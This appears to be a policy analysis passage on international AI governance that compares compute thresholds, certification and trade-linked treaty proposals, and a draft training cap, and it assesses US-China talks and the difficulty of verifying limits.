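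Two countries can apply the same test only if they define and measure the risk in the same way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which compares jurisdictions outside the two AI superpowers, finds that most decide which models to regulate by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical trigger. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea's safety duties start at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

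Other countries would also have struggled to match the June 2026 order against Fable 5. Without specifics from Commerce, a foreign regulator would have had no test to apply, and the order took effect within hours, whereas banks usually get months of notice. The order's purpose was an even bigger problem, because a foreign government has little reason to help keep a model from its own citizens for the benefit of the United States. Basel reciprocity works partly because each country's regulator also wants its own banks to survive a credit bust in the other country.

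### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose giving countries a reason to cooperate by making trade depend on it. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and each government would license and police its own developers. The organization's standards could require licenses for frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centers could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies, which would stop those companies from using foreign cloud providers to get around restrictions.

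Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. To keep its certificate, a country might have to write both restrictions into its law. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, but these restrictions would apply automatically unless governments changed their laws.

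Shipping and aviation work in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization can't enforce its standards itself, but ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international aviation standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties tied to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.

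The ban would be easier to enforce against direct access to an uncertified model than against products made with it. Inspectors can examine a ship in port, but customs officers would struggle to tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of a foreign software package. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left the arrangement, others might stop requiring members to enforce the restrictions. They add that the great powers agree less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons, which all the nuclear states wanted to keep from everyone else.

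Other proposals focus on compute providers, the companies that rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how these companies could keep records for regulators, check what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. If only one country required this, customers could rent chips in another country. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of regulatory arbitrage as one of four reasons for international rules. The others are harm that crosses borders, unequal regulatory capacity and the need for systems to work together. Of the nine policy areas the paper examines, oversight of compute providers has one of the strongest cases for international action.

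In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes adding a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building on existing chip export controls. The agreement would give the restricting countries more influence over a country that wants to host developers but makes no chips.

### A draft treaty to stop larger training runs

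*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and proposes a halt led by the United States and China, possibly for decades. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a likely cause of human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already called for a global moratorium.

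The 2025 draft sets two limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |

Under the proposed agreement, DeepSeek's R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would be too large to train again, though people could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% efficiency, 16 such chips would take 18 days to reach the lower limit of about 10²² operations and about five years to reach the upper limit of about 10²⁴.

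The draft treaty also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise gradually weaken its limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, an amount the treaty leaves unrestricted.

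Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years. They admit that their plan would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. An appendix describes a staged version that starts with information exchanges.

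### The dispute over how much time is needed

Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September 2026, set out three steps: embedded evaluators, joint action by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The November sequel develops the domestic part. Its discussion of China is mostly limited to a footnote welcoming the new incident hotline and a warning that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

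The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He grants that Amodei never explicitly claims domestic rules would be enough. The project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. It names the draft by Scher and colleagues as one possible deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would have American developers resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

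The project's model suggests that the two sides disagree less about the size of the lead than about how much delay is enough. It assumes that Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. In the median result, this delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. Still, delays of that size roughly fit within the lead, which the project puts at four to eight months. The United States might therefore manage without an agreement with China if Amodei is right that careful development needs only somewhat more time, but no plausible estimate of the lead is long enough if it needs five years.

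Export controls could lengthen the lead, which is partly why Amodei wants to keep them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. But Chinese developers are only months behind in models despite that gap, so gaining the years that Lifland wants would take much tighter controls or better protection against distillation.

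Lifland's plan leaves little time for negotiation. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about a year to negotiate, and those two countries had decades of practice in inspecting each other's weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that the six months available to a unilateral American pause would run out well before then. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, which would be enough time for a negotiation as quick as New START's but not for a slower one.

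### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them an "AI Dialogue". The next meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

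Before he left for China that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would help with reciprocity, because regulators in both countries would need to get the same result from the same test, but it would not oblige either of them to act on the result.

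Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had said something similar about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state media article, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

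By early December, the public results were an agreed incident channel and a statement about military use. Neither government had announced a limit on training, a common test for releasing models or a promise to act when the other restricts a developer. If the United States stopped OpenAI from training a model, nothing in the agreement would oblige China to impose any requirement on DeepSeek. Washington might be able to use the incident channel to explain why it had acted, which a Chinese regulator would need to know before deciding whether Chinese companies had the same problem.

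The Commerce Department issued its rules against renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies on November 16, three days before the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The American rules may lengthen the lead that Amodei wants to protect, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a shared limit is meant for safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

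### Inspectors, countries that stay out and countries that gain

Any limit on training is hard to verify if it is set at a small amount of computing. Using the same assumptions about chips, a developer could reach the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft treaty bans training in 90 days with about 320 H100s, which would cost roughly $10 million. Scher and colleagues propose using intelligence agencies, power monitoring, purchase records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find hidden chips. Inspectors would need physical access because remote checks are at an early stage and an owner might not install the software. Without that access, each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

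A foreign inspector who sees how a developer trains its models could pass the methods to a rival at home. Trager and colleagues note that countries are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to gain nuclear technology. They propose letting each government inspect its own developers, which protects secrets but requires every other country to trust that government. This might work between Britain and Canada, but it would be much harder for the United States and China.

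Amodei's proposed waiting period, a domestic measure for slowing AI research, would be one of the hardest rules to extend to China. It controls how a company uses a finished model internally, which is harder to check than a limit on training because the computing involved looks much like the computing that serves customers. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference in San Francisco, but Beijing is unlikely to give Americans nearly the same access as employees at DeepSeek.

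Countries that stay outside an agreement gain more as others join. In the earlier example, country C picked up 15 units of X's sales when A acted alone against X, but 43 units when A and B both applied the test to all their developers. A small state could gain in the same way by hosting data centers, which would bring construction work, electricity sales and tax revenue while the local government bore little of the risk.

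Trade penalties would not deter all such states. Suppose hosting is worth $300 million a year to a country, and staying uncertified costs it a tenth of its exports. A country that exports $5 billion would lose $500 million and should join. One that exports $1 billion would lose only $100 million and would do better to stay out. Refusing to supply chips would threaten the second country more, since it can't host a frontier developer without them. Trager and colleagues also suggest making membership easier by having the international organization monitor companies for governments that lack the staff.

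The United States has used chip supplies to restrict hosting without a treaty. Its November rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but HeadTopics reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule therefore blocks Chinese customers' access to those data centers, but a restricted American developer could still expand there unless Washington removed its exemption.
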